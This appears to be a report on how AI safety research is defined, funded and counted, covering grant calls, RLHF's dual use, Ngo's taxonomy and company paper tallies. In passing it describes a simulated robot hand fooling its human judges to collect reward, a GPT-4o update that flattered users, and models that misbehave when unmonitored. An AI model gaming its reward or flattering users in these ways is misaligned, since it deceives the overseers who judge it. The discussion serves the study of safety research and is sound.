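In February 2025 the grant holders and other researchers met at the University of Pennsylvania for a workshop organized by Rajeev Alur, who leads SpecsRL. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* describes the workshop as a way to broaden the programme's scope. The resulting report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), sets out a research agenda but doesn't evaluate the awards.

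Much of the report supports the thinking behind the clause. The participants wanted safety to be a "first-class design objective" in learning algorithms, where the main requirement had traditionally been accuracy. They thought a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe, which an accuracy score would not show. The report also argues that safety is hard to make money from and so gets less priority in industry, which makes it a good use of government research funds. The same argument justifies refusing the accuracy team, whose work industry already has a reason to do.

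However, the participants didn't settle on one definition of safety, and some of the meanings they discussed fit badly with the clause. One suggested meaning for generative AI was the absence of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The organizers had also invited researchers working to make large models more factual and better at logical reasoning, because the organizers considered this work critical to safety. AI companies compete on these qualities. A project to raise a chatbot's score on factual questions would fit the workshop's agenda, but a strict reviewer could have rejected it under the 2023 clause.

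The workshop also counted protection against attackers as safety again. One of its four working groups dealt with attacks and defences, and the report lists safety with respect to adversaries as one of three types of safety. If a later programme adopted this agenda, an auditor comparing the two programmes would see safety funding grow partly because the definition of safety had broadened.

### Two calls from 2025

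Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, issued a call for proposals two years after NSF's. In *Request for Proposals* (2025), it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. It listed 21 research areas and gave priority to applications within them, so the call mainly selected applications by topic. It admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew.

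Open Philanthropy also applied a light test of purpose. It described two concerns, how to control AI agents near human level and how to find safety techniques that would still work on far more capable systems, and warned applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these. An applicant who chose a topic for other reasons could probably come up with a connection when asked.

The call has no general equivalent of NSF's clause, but *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy's guide to the 21 areas, applies a similar criterion in one area. Proposals there had to exclude hallucinations and honest mistakes, because Open Philanthropy expected these failures to become less common as developers made their models more capable. This criterion excludes problems that general improvement is likely to fix anyway, whereas NSF excluded general improvement as a way of fixing problems. An applicant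 can use it to tell from the problem alone whether a project qualifies. But it depends on a forecast, and if hallucinations persist in very capable models, it will have excluded useful work.

The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with an initial budget of £15 million. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round provides over £27 million for more than 60 projects. The money comes from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

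The programme's eligibility wording mixes tests of effect and purpose. In *How to apply* the institute offers to fund research that "contributes to AI alignment and control", which describes an effect. It awards the money before anyone knows the results, so this wording can only refer to expected effects. In *Our priority research areas* it describes a purpose, saying that projects in scope "will aim to address" one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* it tells applicants to choose a priority area, which is a topic, and suggests that they explain why their problem matters to the institute's priorities. The institute encouraged applicants who were unsure to apply and let it decide.

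None of the five assessment criteria penalizes a gain in capability. They cover relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use, and whether the team and its resources are likely to deliver. In one funded project, which the institute describes as an attempt to make training easier to predict and steer, the researchers will also test whether a change to the model can "speed up convergence and improve performance". NSF's clause might have admitted this project too, because the safety benefit is supposed to come from steering the training. The project might have more trouble passing a differential test.

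The institute's separate Challenge Fund applies a counterfactual test to the funding, asking for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A researcher deeply worried about AI would fail this test if another funder had already agreed to pay, while one who had never thought much about safety could pass it if the project fitted the institute's remit.

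## Training on human feedback: safety research that improved the product

A grantmaker classifies a project before it starts, but other people can use any useful method it produces for purposes the grantmaker never considered. The best-known case in AI safety is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. Researchers worried about advanced AI turned it into a practical technique, and within about five years companies were using it to build chatbots for the general public.

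### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to get more reward. This is straightforward for a video game, which already has a score. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores answers to medical questions, so RLHF learns one from people's choices between answers.

Developers usually start with a language model that has learnt only to continue text. If a user asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, it might reply with more questions about painkillers, because web pages often contain lists of questions. The developers first train it to imitate answers that people have written. Then they have it write two answers to the same question and pay someone to say which is better, repeating this thousands of times.

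Next they train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is 73%. If the person chose B, the training algorithm lowers A's score relative to B's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the prediction.

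Finally, the original model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This can continue for a very large number of answers without further human work. But the scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the people compared, and a model trained hard enough on them will produce strange answers that score well but that nobody would like. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from the original.

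Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. The model learns to give whatever answers people prefer, which can include warnings about overdoses. But a preference for confident answers would teach it to sound confident even when it is wrong about the dose.

### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Others had trained systems on human preferences before, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) made the approach practical for modern neural networks. Its six authors, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included the safety researchers Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and Dario Amodei. They presented the work partly as a response to the worry that AI systems' objectives might not match human values.

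"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes experiments in which people compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of simulated robots and Atari games. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula. OpenAI also reported that a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learnt to hover between the object and the camera, and was rewarded because this looked like grasping to the people judging the clips.

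OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language models, first for summaries and similar tasks and later for following instructions in general. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also gave truthful answers more often and produced somewhat less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but it showed no clear improvement on tests of bias. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

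OpenAI used much the same procedure for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and training on preferences became a normal stage in building a chatbot. Developers have since changed many parts of the procedure. Some replace human comparisons with another model's judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. For mathematics and programming, developers often reward answers that pass an automatic check, which needs no human preferences.

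People who survey the safety field still tend to include this kind of training. The first annual shallow review, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, listed RLHF and DPO first among a dozen or so imperfect techniques that together made up the field's "de facto agenda". The 2025 edition covers similar work in its category for improving models by optimizing their output. Surveys of company safety papers also treat human feedback as a safety topic.

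The word "aligned" has helped make this research harder to classify. Commenters on *Defining alignment research* trace the habit of calling current models "aligned" to OpenAI's announcements of 2021 and 2022, and one of them had complained at the time that it would cause confusion. A company that calls a chatbot aligned because it follows instructions can easily describe any work on following instructions as alignment research.

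### Whether a method can have a purpose

Four projects, one of them imaginary, illustrate this use of feedback. Two are the 2017 experiments and InstructGPT. The imaginary one is an online shop that trains its sales assistant on customers' ratings to sell more shoes. The last is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI concluded that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

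| Project | Purpose test | Effect test | Topic test that lists RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and simulated robots, 2017 | Yes | Not directly | Yes |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes, in part | Yes | Yes |
| Shop assistant | No | Perhaps, by accident | Yes |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | No | No | Yes |

The topic test classifies projects by their method, so it gives the same answer for all four. It would count the GPT-4o update as safety work even though the update made the model worse in a way that safety researchers had specifically warned about. The purpose test separates the projects, but only if it is based on each team's own reasons for doing the work. Christiano and his colleagues' reasons for running the 2017 experiments are no evidence about why a shop would use the same method to train a sales assistant years later.

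This seems right for the shop, but a project-by-project rule leaves harder cases. Suppose a company sets up a team to make its reward models more accurate. The product team will use the results to make answers more pleasant, and the safety team will use them to catch dangerous advice. The company would pay for the team even without the safety use, so under the counterfactual test none of its budget is safety spending. Much of what companies now spend on human feedback would probably fail the test too. A project on what happens when human judges can't tell a good answer from a bad one has a better claim to be safety work, at least until customers start to notice the bad answers and give the company a commercial reason to fund it.

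Some researchers look for projects that benefit both safety and capabilities. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a post on a site for MIT Media Lab alumni, describes the incentives for individuals and organizations to work where the two overlap, and is addressed partly to capabilities researchers. That could be good advice for someone choosing a project, but anyone adding up spending on each kind of research has to decide which purpose was the main one or risk counting the same money in both totals.

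### Christiano's defence and the critics

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his own RLHF work from 2017 to 2020. But he didn't claim that all RLHF research is safety work, and he rejected the loose association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment.

His main argument is that researchers need to build the simple solution before they can work productively on its failures. He expected problems with plain RLHF once people could no longer judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. The remedies that interested him, such as giving the human judges AI assistants, also require a system to learn from a limited supply of expensive human judgments. Before 2017, many of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical for ordinary engineering reasons, so they took little interest in what might go wrong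 with it later. He hoped that showing it worked would get people to study the harder problems.

This safety benefit depends on follow-up research into how to judge outputs that people can't judge themselves. A company that adopts RLHF gets a more useful chatbot right away, whether or not that research succeeds. If the follow-up comes late or fails, the commercial benefit may be most of what the original research achieved.

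Critics in the safety community argue that RLHF research did net harm. Their best evidence is that GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 without causing much public excitement, while ChatGPT attracted millions of users within days and set off a race among companies to release competitors. If RLHF made the difference, safety researchers brought money and competitors into the field and left everyone less time to prepare for more dangerous systems. The InstructGPT result makes it plausible that RLHF did, since people preferred the model trained with it to one more than a hundred times its size.

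Christiano replied that RLHF mattered much less to the business than this suggests. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more important, companies would have had increasingly strong reasons to develop it themselves. In the discussion under his post, he attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its being a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. He also argued that holding RLHF back would at best have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer, and that progress would then have been more abrupt once they realized what the systems could do.

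The InstructGPT experiments partly support both sides. People liked a version trained only to imitate human answers much more than plain GPT-3, as Christiano's reply requires, but they liked the RLHF version even more. The same OpenAI project produced both versions, so a critic can blame safety researchers for the imitation training too. A critic could also answer the point about abrupt progress later by saying that even a short delay has value if more people are working on safety by the end of it.

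If, as Christiano replies, companies would soon have developed RLHF for their own reasons, then safety researchers bear little blame for speeding up commercial AI, but they also deserve little credit for preventing dangerous answers from today's chatbots. They would mostly deserve credit for what they learnt by having the method a few years early. That claim is reasonable for the work of 2017 to 2020, but it gets weaker for each later project that uses the method.

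### Ngo's argument against sorting by impact

Ngo's *Defining alignment research* (August 2024) uses RLHF as its first example of alignment research that also increased capability. RLHF makes language models more obedient, he writes, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. He thinks that "alignment" and "capabilities" primarily describe AI systems and that applying the words to research causes trouble. It makes sense to ask whether InstructGPT is better aligned than GPT-3 and whether it is more capable. The answer to both may be yes, which doesn't settle whether the research behind it was alignment or capabilities research.

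His doubts about predicting the impact of research apply to much more than RLHF. Researchers trained models to criticize other models' answers, as a way of supervising those models, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Techniques for extracting what a model has learned could also yield useful knowledge about protein folding from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. MIRI kept its theoretical work secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

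Ngo illustrates how much alignment researchers disagree about which impacts are good by contrasting Christiano with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who considers most existing research useless or harmful. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about RLHF's influence on ChatGPT and still disagree about whether RLHF counts as safety work under an effect test.

The shop assistant is an example of what Ngo calls applications research, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. Spending on it shouldn't be counted as safety spending, or automatically as capabilities spending.

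### Sorting by worst cases and cognition

Ngo would instead sort research by how much it focuses on worst-case behaviour and on cognition. A model's worst behaviour may be very rare and may happen mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Researchers can search for such behaviour by attacking the model, but they will find only what they are clever enough to provoke.

Ngo borrows his terms for the study of cognition from psychology, where behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied only stimulus and response, and cognitivists later insisted on studying the mind as well. He thinks most machine-learning researchers are still behaviourists. Scientific curiosity in general would be too broad a criterion for safety work, because research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, will mostly help people design better optimizers.

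Combining the two properties gives Ngo's grid of examples:

| | Engineering | Behaviourist science | Cognitivist science |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average case** | Scaling | Optimization science | Concept-based interpretability |
| **Pessimistic case** | RLHF | Scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability |
| **Worst case** | Adversarial robustness | AI control | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models on more data. AI control is the search for safeguards that work even against a model trying to get round them. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Ngo classes research near the top left as capabilities research and research near the bottom right as alignment research, with a spectrum in between.

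RLHF is one step from scaling and three from agent foundations, so by this measure the most widely used product of alignment research is closer to capabilities research. This fits how RLHF works, since developers collect judgments of typical answers and don't need to know how the model produces them. A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* suggested replacing the worst-case criterion with a distinction between robust and fragile methods, where a fragile method works only if you can tolerate failures and correct the system after each one. RLHF seems fragile in this sense. For example, OpenAI could tolerate the flattering update because it could withdraw it.

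The reviewer also pointed out that even research that most such distinctions favor can advance capabilities. For example, understanding a model's inner workings can help someone who wants to make the model stronger. Ngo's grid therefore doesn't show that a project is harmless. A more important limitation for a budget is that the grid classifies whole subfields, so the 2017 experiments and the shop assistant fall in the same cell.

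### The two counterexamples to a definition by goal

The commenter who wanted to define alignment research by the researcher's main goal could use that definition to tell those two projects apart. Ngo objected that it excludes interpretability research done out of curiosity and includes a frontier training run done for the sake of alignment.

The commenter accepted the first consequence, answering that research done purely from interest in how neural networks work is basic science, neither alignment nor capabilities. He thought it would be better if people doing such research switched to alignment, for instance by asking how a very capable system trained with RLHF would behave when it had a real opportunity to take over. But he felt less strongly about them than about people doing capabilities research.

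Ngo objected with the example of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability who he thinks has done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. He knows Olah and is confident that Olah cares about alignment, but he can't tell whether Olah's motivation is 10% curiosity and 90% alignment or the reverse, and he doubts that the ratio is meaningful. An auditor would therefore have no basis for counting a percentage of a curious researcher's salary as safety spending. Ngo also thinks curiosity is one of the best predictors of important breakthroughs, so he would rather an interpretability team hire someone fascinated by neural networks than someone who mainly wants AI to go well.

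Other commenters on the post disagreed, and one preferred to hire the person who cared. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called Olah's work interesting but close to irrelevant to alignment. When asked whether he had inferred this from Olah's motives, he said no, he had based it on his own detailed picture of the problem. His list of relevant work included Christiano's, though he rated Christiano's later research on getting models to reveal what they know above RLHF. The thread is good evidence for Ngo's claim that researchers disagree about effects, since two well-informed people reached opposite conclusions about the same published work.

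### A team's priority as the purpose

*Defining alignment research* also gives an argument for the purpose test, though Ngo uses it to support his worst-case criterion. In an ideal world, he writes, most software engineering would count as cybersecurity work, because engineers would build security in from the start. In practice, highly secure systems require different skills and typically don't get built "unless it's some team's main priority". He expects the same of AI, because developers face a lot of pressure to trade worst-case safety for better average performance.

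If he is right, a company that does safety work only as a side effect of improving its product will probably neglect rare and serious failures. Its RLHF programme may remove thousands of the rude answers that customers complain about, but never test how the model behaves when there is no sign that it is being monitored. Spending by a team whose main priority is safety is then worth counting separately, even if the product team prevents more bad answers in total. The argument is weaker for problems that customers notice, because the product team has its own reasons to fix those.

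A team's priority is also easier to check than a researcher's motive. An auditor can read the team's brief, see what its managers measure, and find out what happened when safety work would have delayed a release. Under this version of the purpose test, a researcher on a team assigned to detect deception is doing safety work even if she is there because the problem fascinates her, while a researcher who works on the sales assistant isn't, even if she worries about catastrophe every day.

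The frontier training run is harder to classify. If the team's job is to produce a model that the company will sell, the run fails the purpose test, however the team's members feel about it. But Anthropic has long argued that it needs its own frontier models to do good safety research, and a company with that view could sincerely include safety in the training team's brief. The auditor would then have to apply the counterfactual test and ask whether the company would have trained the same model, at the same size and on the same date, if it had planned no safety research on it. If customers were waiting to pay for the model, it very likely would have.

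## Counting the safety papers of AI companies

Outsiders rarely see a company's team briefs or budgets, so they usually count its publications instead. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) did this for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and wanted governments and philanthropists to know what research the companies were likely to do anyway. Funders who don't consider this may pay for work that a company is already doing. The count covers January 2022 to July 2024, so it leaves out anything the companies have published since.

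### The search for papers

Delaney and colleagues counted a paper only if one of the companies had published it on its website or the first author gave the company as an affiliation. The paper also had to be relevant to "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They went through the websites by hand and wrote a program to search a preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title. They judged relevance from the title and abstract, read further if they were unsure, and put each paper in the one category that fitted it best.

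The count selects papers by topic and defines that topic fairly narrowly. It leaves out ways of fixing systems already in use, technical tools for regulators, and most work on smaller harms. For example, it includes two papers on unlearning (making a trained model lose particular knowledge) as a defence against large-scale risks, but not the companies' papers on removing people's personal data from models.

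The first version of the study counted 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues then found that their code had wrongly excluded some relevant papers from the preprint search. The corrected version, finished on 25 September 2024, counts 80, a 31% increase under the same rule. The text may still contain one outdated figure, since it attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic while the table lists 19.

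### What the relevance rule admits

The rule is a topic test, so it doesn't take motives into account. The last column of the table below summarizes what Delaney and colleagues wrote about the commercial value of each category.

| Category | Papers | Does it make products more useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Yes, much more |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Indirectly |
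| Robustness | 10 | Yes, for high-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Perhaps, through lessons about capability |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | No, it may limit them |
| Honest AI | 3 | Yes, through more reliable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Unlikely soon |
| Unlearning | 2 | Only by allowing wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Hardly |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Yes, where AI agents work together |
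| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Only by allowing wider use |
| **Total** | **80** | |

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately build to misbehave, so that they can study the misbehaviour, much as biologists study mice.

Human feedback accounts for 31 of the 80 papers, or 39%. Without them, 49 papers remain, and interpretability makes up 39% of those. Some human feedback methods were already used in commercial chatbots, such as RLHF with either people or another model as the judge. Others were mostly speculative, such as debate, where two AI systems argue and a person picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues expected the companies to concentrate on the methods that were ready to use, because these bring benefits sooner.

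Riedel and Deibel's rule would probably have excluded most papers on the commercial methods and kept many of those on debate. The published total combines the two groups, so a reader who wants to apply the stricter rule has to go back to the list of papers. Even if the reader accepts every paper on robustness and interpretability, the total could range from 49 to 80, depending on how many of the 31 papers the reader accepts.

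### Why a company would pay for the research

Companies keep some of their research unpublished, so Delaney and colleagues also examined what each category offers a company. They looked at three incentives:

- **Reputation:** safer products attract customers and staff, and avoid embarrassing incidents.
- **Regulation:** the research may help a company comply with present or future rules.
- **Usefulness:** the research may improve the product.

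Delaney and colleagues left out the values of employees and leaders. Reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies, but the researchers couldn't tell how such values would affect the choice of topics, and they thought growing profits might weaken those values.

All three incentives favor research on human feedback, which makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to give advice on committing crimes and, above all, more helpful. The incentives discourage research on model organisms, since publicity about a deliberately deceptive model could alarm people and the results could give governments a reason to regulate. A court might also more easily find a company negligent if its own experiments had revealed the danger. Research on power-seeking could also cost a company money, because an AI agent that manages a supply chain needs some of the persistence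 and planning that worry safety researchers.

Companies have a reason to run safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or tendencies, because they want to show regulators and customers that their models pass. This also gives them a reason to design tests that are easy to pass. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought it valuable for governments and philanthropists to fund evaluation research, however much the companies did. Counting papers doesn't show how demanding the tests are.

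Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which means building systems on principles that make them easier to prove safe. Together, these categories had 3 of the 80 papers. A commenter on LessWrong asked why control wasn't on the list, since it had no papers and the team had found little incentive for companies to work on it. Delaney and colleagues had reasoned that nothing in the companies' incentives ruled control out, so companies might take it up if outside researchers showed that it worked. That seems a weak reason to expect companies to spend much on it.

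In a footnote to the point about usefulness, Delaney and colleagues concede that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research" and that some work could be both. They call the product improvement a "co-benefit" of safety research. But if a company pays for better human feedback because customers like the results, the safety improvement may be the co-benefit. The incentives analysis gives some idea of which papers are open to this objection, but they didn't use it to adjust the total, which counts every paper equally.

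### Missed papers and wide categories

In *IAPS*, a LessWrong post about the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper. Commenters raised more specific objections.

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, estimated that the data missed about half of the company's interpretability output. He listed three missing papers and two blog posts that he considered as good as some Anthropic updates in the data. Oscar Delaney replied that most of the papers had none of the search terms in their titles and weren't linked on DeepMind's website. He wouldn't add them now because making additions for only one company would be inconsistent. The Anthropic updates were included because Anthropic called them papers on its website, and he preferred to accept each company's own label. A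 company can therefore raise its count by calling shorter pieces papers.

The title search also helps explain why the count for multi-agent safety was zero. DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among AI agents, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contains none of the search terms. The search was more likely to find work that its authors advertised as safety research, so it unintentionally acted as a rough test of purpose. Riedel and Deibel had tried to avoid such a test by not requiring papers to mention transformative AI.

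Conmy also complained that the human-feedback category was too broad. He thought it included "basically any post-training paper mentioning 'align'-ing anything" (post-training is the stage that includes RLHF). He then applied the same broad standard to interpretability and named two more DeepMind papers. If Delaney had accepted all five papers, the interpretability count would have risen from 19 to 24.

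The discussion under Stein-Perlman's post then turned to whether the small total showed that most safety research happens outside the companies. Ryan Greenblatt, first author of an influential paper on AI control, said that counting papers wasn't a good strategy. But he thought outside research looked competitive with the companies' own and had probably produced more "differential safety progress". Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, asked what he meant, pointing out that if Greenblatt was subtracting capabilities progress, companies could do far more safety research than everyone else and still rank lower on that measure.

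Greenblatt answered that he was talking only about research "intended to be safety/safety-adjacent", weighted by quality, and that the word "differential" was probably a mistake. So he used purpose to decide which research to compare and effect to decide how much each piece was worth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use purpose and effect in the same way. This approach avoids crediting a company for every accidental improvement, but unlike a paper count, it requires someone to judge both intention and quality.

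### Crediting what outside incentives would not supply

Delaney and colleagues used incentives to make predictions, but TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed using them to decide which research deserves credit. Research would qualify if it might reduce existential risk from AI (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) and if outside forces didn't encourage it enough. Those forces include the market, the government, public opinion and social status in Silicon Valley. The first condition also covers dangers from the research itself, such as bringing powerful AI closer.

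TW123 thought that arguments over whether a company's alignment research is "real" are often really about whether the people doing it deserve praise and whether others should join them. Incentives matter for that question because if customers already pay for as much of some research as safety requires, one more altruist working on it won't add much.

Unlike a purpose test, the proposal doesn't depend on the researcher's motive. An engineer who builds model organisms only for the salary would get credit if the work could reduce the risk and too few people were doing it. TW123 doesn't count concern for others as an outside incentive, so work done out of such concern can also qualify, and a topic doesn't lose credit when other altruists already work on it.

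TW123's criterion also differs from the counterfactual test. Suppose customers would pay for 10 robustness projects a year, but preventing serious accidents would take 40. The counterfactual test excludes the 10 that customers would pay for. TW123 could credit all 40 because the market supplies too few. The word "enough" in the criterion allows this, but applying it requires an estimate of how much robustness research the world needs.

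If the proposal were applied strictly to Delaney's list, counting only the three categories that companies seemed likely to neglect, 3 of the 80 papers would remain. That is probably too strict. For instance, companies have reasons to do safety evaluations but perhaps not to make them rigorous, so the rigorous ones could qualify. The proposal seems sensible as a guide for someone choosing a job, but it would make an awkward annual statistic. A new law requiring some kind of safety research could give companies enough reason to do it, and that research would then stop counting.

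### Two later counts

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a much broader definition. It labelled 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI as "safety and reliability" research. The papers date from January 2020 to March 2025 and come from six American universities and five companies (the three in Delaney's study, plus Meta and Microsoft). Only 383 of the 1,178 come from the companies.

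Strauss and colleagues counted a paper as safety research if it identified or reduced harm from AI, or made models safer or more reliable. Improving reliability was enough to qualify, so their definition comes close to classifying papers only by their effects. They also included policy research and work on systems already in use. They first kept any paper whose title or abstract contained a word from a long list, which included "testing", "control" and "evaluation". This left roughly half of the 9,439 papers, and a language model helped make the final selection. The model must have rejected about three quarters of the remaining papers, so most of the sorting depended on the model.

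They also split credit for each paper among its authors, whereas Delaney and colleagues credited the whole paper to the first author's company. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. After this adjustment, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers and 12% of the universities'.

Strauss and colleagues also tried to measure influence by adding up citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities. Counting citations partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about quality, but developers also cite a paper when they use its method to build a better product. The data are also incomplete. The 2022 InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, seems to be included only as an earlier version with no citation count.

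Their main criticism was that companies neglect what happens after release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, misinformation, persuasion or hallucinations. Delaney's definition would have excluded many such papers, so a company that acted on this criticism might publish a lot more useful research without raising its count in a study like Delaney's.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) is the most recent of these counts by an individual, and its method is much simpler. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. He gave a language model only the titles and asked how likely each was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title at 55% counted fully and one at 45% didn't count, which is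 a harsh way to treat research with two uses.

Finke found that the safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. He warned that a blog post and an indexed paper aren't equivalent, and that Anthropic's product teams may have started publishing more, which would lower its safety share. For example, if a company publishes 10 safety posts and 10 others one year, then 15 and 45 the next, its safety share drops from 50% to 25% even though its safety output has grown by half.

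Commenters on Finke's cross-post found further problems. He had missed posts that Anthropic published only on its separate alignment blog. DeepMind also does a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots that it can publish freely, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Finke had assumed that successful results would appear after about six months, but a commenter replied that they mostly don't. If so, nobody can work out from publications what share of a company's research on frontier models concerns safety, whichever rule they use. Another commenter thought that none of the companies was doing safety work that could prevent a catastrophe, so Finke's count would have been zero on a strict effect test.

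### How the AI Safety Index credits research

Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) as a much better version of his count. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator covers technical safety research.

For that indicator, the institute collects work that is "plausibly helpful" for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse. This tests for effects but sets a low bar, since the research need not have helped anyone yet. Code, data and other substantial outputs can count as well as papers. The institute lists qualifying subjects such as interpretability, model organisms and tests for dangerous capabilities, and it excludes capability-focused research, model cards and papers on hallucinations. Strauss and colleagues, however, complained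 that companies published too little on hallucinations. Stein-Perlman, who had called counting papers crude, compiled the original collection up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to the end of May 2026.

| Count | What qualifies | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Relevant to avoiding large-scale misuse and accidents | Three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 papers |
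| Strauss and colleagues | Reduces harm, or makes models safer or more reliable | Five companies, January 2020 to March 2025 | 383 papers |
| Finke | Title is probably about safety | Three companies, up to 2025 | Share falling at Anthropic, rising at the others |
| Future of Life Institute | Plausibly helpful against large-scale misalignment or misuse | Nine companies, 2023 to May 2026 | 127 items |

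The 127 items consist of 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta and 4 from Alibaba. The institute lists none for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Anthropic's yearly count rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while DeepMind's fell from 13 to 9. Finke's figures, which measure the share of a company's published output that is about safety, fell at Anthropic and rose at DeepMind. The two results are compatible because the institute counts safety publications rather than their share of output, but a journalist could use them to write contradictory articles about the same company.

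By 2026, the prediction that companies would neglect model organisms also looked doubtful, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute reports that staff at both companies were mentoring outside researchers on model organisms and control.

The institute doesn't convert these counts into points. Seven experts reviewed the evidence, though not all of them graded every domain. Research is one of four indicators in the Existential Safety domain, alongside the company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for outside researchers. The experts graded the domain as a whole and chose their own weights for the indicators. If they had weighted the indicators equally, research would have made up a quarter of one domain out of six, or about 4% of the overall grade.

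Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in the domain, though Anthropic had 18 more items, and Google DeepMind got a D. Meta, with 9 items, and Alibaba, with 4, both got an F. The institute says the top three scored above the rest only because of their stronger record of research and support for outside researchers, since reviewers found that none had an explicit safety strategy.

The institute also gives a reason more closely related to purpose, saying that companies which publish their safety findings "signal a commitment to safety". This signal isn't very reliable because, as the incentives analysis suggests, a company can publish plausibly helpful research to hire good researchers or reassure regulators.

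Some reviewers also doubted the effects. One objected to a company using interpretability as its main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", meaning that finding a dangerous goal inside a model doesn't remove it. Another thought alignment was arguably working too well in some of the worst recent cases, in which chatbots flattered vulnerable users or helped people with cyberattacks. Papers on interpretability and alignment can qualify for the institute's list, but the reviewers could still give a company little credit for them.

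## Counting safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences

The company counts mostly leave out universities, nonprofits and independent researchers. A tracker released in 2026 includes them if their papers got into ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. Its developers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety papers, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the developers' summary of the results.

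| Year | Safety papers | Safety share | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
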